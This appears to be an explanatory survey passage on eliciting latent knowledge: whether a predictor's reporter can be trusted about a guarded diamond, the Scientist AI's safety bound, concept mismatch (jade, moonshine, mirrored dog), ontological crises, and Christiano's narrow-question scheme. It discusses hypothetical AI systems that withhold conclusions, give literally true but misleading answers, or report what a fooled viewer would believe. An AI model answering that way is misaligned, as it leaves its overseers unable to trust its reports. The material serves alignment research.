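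The system might also fail to find a good theory in words. As a last resort, the 2025 proposal allows a theory to contain all the parameters of a specialised neural network, though the prior would count heavily against such a long theory. If the footage were predictable only with such a network, the information about the diamond would be inside it, and the owner would again need a reporter to read it.

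### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also hold for non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. They define an agent as any rule that gives a way of answering for each set of circumstances, with no mention of desires or plans. Training scores the agent's answers using only variables the developers can observe. A predictor fits this definition if its answer is a probability and its score is a loss. If that loss covered only statements whose truth someone had recorded, a predictor that reported people's opinions about everything else could score as well as an honest one.

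The 2026 design suggests a reply. The theorem about perfect feedback assumes that training doesn't favor any system over another that performs equally well. But Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only when *every* answer, including those about latent variables, equals the correct Bayesian probability. After the scale reading, an answer of 90% would have a higher loss than an answer of 6%, even though nobody had looked at the diamond, so training with this loss would favor the 6% answer.

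This is a sound reply if developers can build the loss. Calculating the correct probabilities exactly would take far too much computation, so they would have to score answers by how well they fit the records, the prior and one another. As Farquhar and colleagues showed for probes, consistency alone leaves many possible answers, so the prior would have to rule out many of the wrong ones. It would also have to connect each sentence with the right variable. Friedl and colleagues assume that every variable has a unique name, and Bengio and colleagues stipulate that each sentence has a variable that is 1 when the sentence is true, but neither paper proves that the prior would make the right connections.

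The two groups also mean different things by honesty. For Friedl and colleagues, an honest answer is the one to which the system itself assigns the highest probability. For Bengio and colleagues, an honest predictor approximates the correct Bayesian probability and doesn't choose its answers for their effects. They acknowledge that its hidden layers might contain conclusions that its answers don't reveal. It could therefore answer "50%" even if its hidden layers contain the conclusion that someone tampered with the camera. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The owner could accept this, because an answer of 50% is enough to reject a plan, although the owner would also reject some good plans.

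Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with a similar loss. The second is the factor by which training can increase that share. They expect both to be small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a chatbot's replies causes serious harm only if it wrongly approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

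They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a misunderstood word would make the errors far from independent. If the predictor took "the diamond is in the vault" to mean that a viewer would think it was there, that one mistake would produce a wrong answer every time a thief left a good fake.

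## Questions whose terms do not fit the machine's concepts

Some questions contain words that cover two or more things the predictor distinguishes. The questioner's usage then doesn't determine one correct translation into the predictor's concepts, and an answer can be literally true and still mislead. By contrast, the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" has a clear intended meaning, even if a predictor gets it wrong.

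### Jade and moonshine

The restatement of the problem in logical terms includes two examples. In the first, it is 1763 and the vault holds a lump of jade. People won't find out for another century that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, which is what the owner needs, though the owner doesn't know this. The predictor distinguishes the two minerals and forecasts that a plan will turn the jadeite into nephrite. If the owner asks "Is the lump of jade still in the vault?", the reporter answers "yes". This is true by the usage of 1763, and the owner has no reason to find the question ambiguous, so the owner approves the plan and loses the jadeite.

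A reporter that uses the concepts people would eventually arrive at can mislead its questioner, as the second example shows. The vault holds a bottle of moonshine, but nobody yet distinguishes moonshine from water, so the owner calls it a "bottle of water". A robber swaps it for a bottle of H₂O. The reporter has refined "water" to mean H₂O, so when the owner asks whether a bottle of water is still in the vault, it answers "yes". The answer is true in the reporter's improved English, but that sounds just like the owner's English, so the owner wrongly concludes that the robber failed.

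The author calls this example somewhat contrived. It also mixes two problems, as a table of the possible answers shows.

| The bottle contains | Answer if "water" covers both liquids | Answer if "water" means H₂O only |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshine | Yes | No |
| H₂O | Yes | Yes |

The owner wants "yes" only in the first row. The old meaning of "water" gives "yes" in both rows, so it hides the swap just as "jade" hides the conversion. The refined meaning is worse because it gives "no" when the moonshine is safe and "yes" when it is gone. If people had narrowed "water" to mean moonshine instead, the refined answers would have been right in both rows. So whether a refinement helps depends on which liquid the owner cares about, and we can't determine that from chemistry or the owner's past usage.

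### Beliefs, information and knowledge

The same author distinguishes three aims of increasing difficulty. *Eliciting latent beliefs* means learning what the predictor believes about questions we can already ask. The jade reporter does this, but it passes on the predictor's mistakes and leaves out whatever our words can't express. *Eliciting latent information* means learning everything the predictor believes, or at least getting a warning when an answer leaves something out. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in the strict sense, also requires checking that the predictor's beliefs are true.

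The author would begin with beliefs, because anyone who checked them for truth would need checking too. But the author suspects that knowing a system's beliefs is enough to keep it on our side only if we have access to *all* its thoughts. A reporter limited to our present vocabulary can't give us that access, so the second aim matters more for safety than its place in the middle suggests.

### Warning that an answer hides a distinction

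Ideally, the reporter would teach the owner some mineralogy and then answer. If it can't, the author wants it to say "yes" and add that the answer passes over details the owner lacks the concepts to understand. The proposed procedure is:

1. List the candidate answers, here "yes" and "no".
2. Work out how true each answer would be, from 0 to 1, under every way people might refine their concepts. Carry each refinement far enough to capture everything relevant that the predictor believes, and perhaps give likelier refinements more weight.
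3. Measure how much each answer's truth value varies across the refinements.
4. If it varies little, average the values and give the answer with the highest average.
5. If it varies a lot, give the answer that does best in the questioner's present concepts, together with a warning.

Suppose people are equally likely to keep "jade" for both minerals or restrict it to jadeite. If nobody touches the lump, "yes" has the value 1 under both refinements, so its variance is zero and the owner gets a plain "yes". If the plan converts the lump to nephrite, the values are 1 and 0. Their variance is 0.25, the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 1, and the owner gets a warning.

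The example works because it leaves out a third refinement, which restricts "jade" to nephrite. Under that refinement, "yes" has the value 0 for the untouched lump, so the procedure would give a warning even if nothing had happened. One remedy is to consider only refinements under which the lump was originally jade. But this still allows stranger refinements, such as one under which "jade" stops applying to the stone at noon tomorrow, and almost any answer varies under some refinement like that. The procedure therefore depends heavily on the weights, which have to reflect how people would actually revise their concepts.

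The author suggests that interpretability experts could teach this behaviour by pretending to answer people with coarser concepts, such as people from 1763. The experts could supply many such examples, but only for distinctions they understand themselves.

Even if such a procedure worked, more and more answers would come with a warning as predictors improved. The warnings would achieve nothing if the owner approved the plans anyway, but rejecting every plan that triggered one would limit the vault to what human experts could have done, leaving little reason to build a more capable system. The author fears this problem may be unavoidable.

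### Applying an identifier to its own output

Another response to Christiano and colleagues argues that no automatic method could learn from a limited set of labels how far to extend our concepts. It begins by supposing that such a method exists, and its premises are:

- The question has a definite answer in every case under consideration.
- People can label an "easy set" of cases perfectly and can recognise which cases belong to it.
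- From those labels, the method finds a reporter that never says "yes" when the truth is "no". It may wrongly say "no".
- The reporter correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
- However large the easy set becomes, developers can find a predictor whose internal states make such a reporter possible.

If the reporter's new "yes" is certain to be right, developers can add that case to the labels and run the method again, perhaps with a predictor trained on different sensors. They can also combine two sets of "yes" answers that have no mistakes, and the result will have no mistakes either. So the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly, including cases far stranger than any in the original labels.

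The response then argues that extending a concept to strange cases takes knowledge of people's goals. Its example is a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. When a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, the organisers could sensibly have classed the pilot either way, and they chose according to what they needed the distinction for. But the easy labels concerned plain matters of fact, so it is hard to see how they could contain knowledge of anyone's goals. A method that stopped before the strange cases would face the same problem, because it would have to know when our concepts no longer serve our purposes. The response concludes that such a method is probably impossible, though its authors admit they have no formal proof. They don't rule out that people could come to understand a predictor piece by piece.

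Commenters objected to both halves of the argument. One argued that a method could improve forever without solving every case. Suppose the task is to decide whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and people can label only short, simple ones. A method could extend the labels by ignoring one blank space at the end of an essay, then two, then three, and never learn to classify a single difficult essay. The authors agreed and suggested requiring each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases. At 10% a round, less than 1% would remain after 44 rounds, but this assumes much more than solving one new case each round.

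Others objected that no reporter is ever certain. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of no wrong labels after 100 rounds would be about 37%. The authors replied that developers could train several reporters on different sensors and accept only the cases where they all agree. That helps if the reporters' mistakes are independent, but a good fake might fool both a camera and a laser scanner.

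Several commenters said that repetition can't create information, so the final answers must already follow from the original labels. The authors accepted this, since they were using the repetition to discredit the method, not to recommend it. They still see how much the original labels imply as an open question, and repetition might just be a slow way to work that out.

The most damaging objection is that the argument seems to need a strict first premise for the repetition and a relaxed one for the conclusion about values. The strict premise excludes any case in which the question has no definite answer. The foreign pilot is such a case, so a method that answered every permitted case would never have to classify this pilot. If the premise is relaxed to include such cases, it becomes implausible that suitable predictors always exist, and absurd conclusions are unsurprising.

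A weaker version survives this objection. One commenter proposed that a reporter could decline to answer when features that always went together in training, such as having a licence and having experience, stop occurring together. In reply, an author described robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't live on any food on Earth, because the molecules in the food have the wrong handedness. A mirrored diamond, however, is as good as the original, and moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond is harmless. So a reporter that recognises unfamiliar changes still can't tell which of them matter unless it knows what people want from dogs and diamonds.

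The reporter could refuse to answer in both cases. The author agreed that refusing would be good, but thought it hard to build a reporter that refuses when it should without knowing a lot about our values. Developers could add a rule against mirror images, but another similar change would need its own rule. They could also forbid every very sophisticated plan, but less cautious systems would have an advantage over theirs. The difficulty is real, though the authors haven't shown that it can't be overcome.

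### Carrying a goal into a new world model

An agent that replaces its model of the world has to extend its concepts in much the same way. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent with a *utility function*, which gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. If the agent adopts a new model with different states, the function no longer applies, a problem De Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. For instance, an agent may have the goal of keeping a room warm, with warmth defined by the movement of the room's atoms, and then switch to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

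One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world itself, and an agent whose goal is defined by a signal may manipulate it.

His own method builds a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. For each new state *s*, the map gives a probability to each old state *o*, and the new utility is the average of the old ones:

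U_new(s) = sum over old states o of φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

A second map translates old states into new ones. De Blanc chooses the two maps together so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, forecasts the result of an action there and translates that forecast back, the result should nearly match the new model's direct forecast. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

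De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, with the resulting utilities for two goals. De Blanc discusses only the goal of standing at the right end, but his map also gives the values for the second goal.

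| New square | Matches old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end carries over cleanly because the agent can see it. The new middle square corresponds to no single old square, so its value for the second goal is a compromise. The method can't show that 0.503 is what the agent's designers would have wanted.

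In the jade case, the method would give the same result as the misleading reporter, because it preserves the old goal along with the distinctions it fails to make. If the old model has one state for jade and neither the old sensors nor the old actions distinguish the minerals, φ sends both jadeite and nephrite to that state. They get the same utility, so the agent has no reason to avoid converting one into the other.

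De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. He hoped that studying how people reinterpret their own values would suggest a better method.

### Humans who work for ants

In the jade case, the owner lacks one distinction that people later learned. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers a gap that no teaching could close. We can't give examples of options that humans could never conceive of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and asks what the ants could have told them to do. He answers with short memoirs by the humans.

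In the first, the humans do only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease kills the ants, the humans can't help because they have never studied disease. In the next, the humans are free to act as they like and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

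Other humans are allowed only to answer questions, which Conitzer compares to the Scientist AI. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain a deadly fungus, and the colonies collapse. Humans who are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise do slightly better. They can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop a medicine. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand such an option would no longer be much like ants.

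The humans who answer questions are the closest to a reporter, and they fail partly because of what they choose to say. Ants have no concept of a fungus, but a human who can tell them where a predator is might also be able to tell them that ants die at a certain place. The ants wouldn't need to know why. But the answer helps only if they have a safe alternative, and against the fungus they may have none.

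The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, since ants could never learn what a fungus is, but people did learn to tell jadeite from nephrite. Conitzer considers whether AI might end up only somewhat ahead of us, so that people could follow its reasoning with enough help. He isn't convinced, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He also suggests that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one far better than us at engineering but not at everything, and that their methods may suit it well. For AI that is to us as we are to ants, he thinks alignment might require solving every problem in philosophy.

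### Whether straightforward questions are enough

Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid most of this by asking only questions with clear answers and leaving harder ones for people to answer later, when they are wiser. They argue that if it is unclear whether someone is alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the planner can reject the plan without an exact answer.

They care most about questions of *why* things look normal. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI has no concept of a lasting chair, but it should still say "yes" if the chair looks the same because nobody has disturbed it. If someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people might argue about whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because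 nothing happened to it.

They apply the same idea to words that rest on a false theory. Suppose people believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes the flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus made them ill, a reporter should say that miasma was present, because the virus actually produces the pattern people call miasma. If a terrorist poisoned each guest separately, it should say there was none.

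This approach works well for both opening examples. The 1763 owner can ask whether anyone has done anything to the stone without needing the word "jadeite", and the owner of the moonshine can ask whether anyone has switched the bottle. The honest answer to either question exposes the problem. These questions work because the owner wants a particular object left alone.

They work less well when the owner wants something changed. The dog's owner has asked for surgery, so every plan, good or bad, does something to the dog. Asking about the week after the surgery would help, since a starving dog is easy to recognise. But some changes have no effects that the owner would recognise as bad, or none until the change is too late to reverse.

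For long-term consequences, Christiano and colleagues propose a chain of delegation. Today's owner uses narrow questions about the next 24 hours to choose which possible future self to trust, and might, for example, prefer one who has eaten properly. The AI predicts whom that person would trust next, and so on through a long series of people, each a little wiser. The last person judges the original plan. The proposal assumes that people can keep learning, so it would not help Conitzer's ants, who will understand no more about fungi after a thousand generations than they do now.

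The chain can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow questions wouldn't reveal this manipulation. They suggest comparing many futures that look equally good today. For example, if the person could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and only one leads to a love of paperclips, the AI should give the conclusion reached in that future little weight.

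But the unusual future is sometimes the healthy one. They imagine that most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, while ordinary air would not. Choosing the most common outcome would then favour madness, so they add a preference for conditions like those people have always lived in. They present all this as a best guess that needs much more work.

The jade owner could still lose under this scheme. Suppose a plan would convert all jadeite into nephrite before anyone had learned the difference. The owner would see nothing wrong the next day, and asking whether anyone had touched the stones would help only if the owner thought to ask about stones in general. People a century later might object, but Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict the opinions of such distant people in any detail. They expect it to keep people's options open, which here would require treating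 the difference between jadeite and nephrite as worth preserving before anyone could say why.
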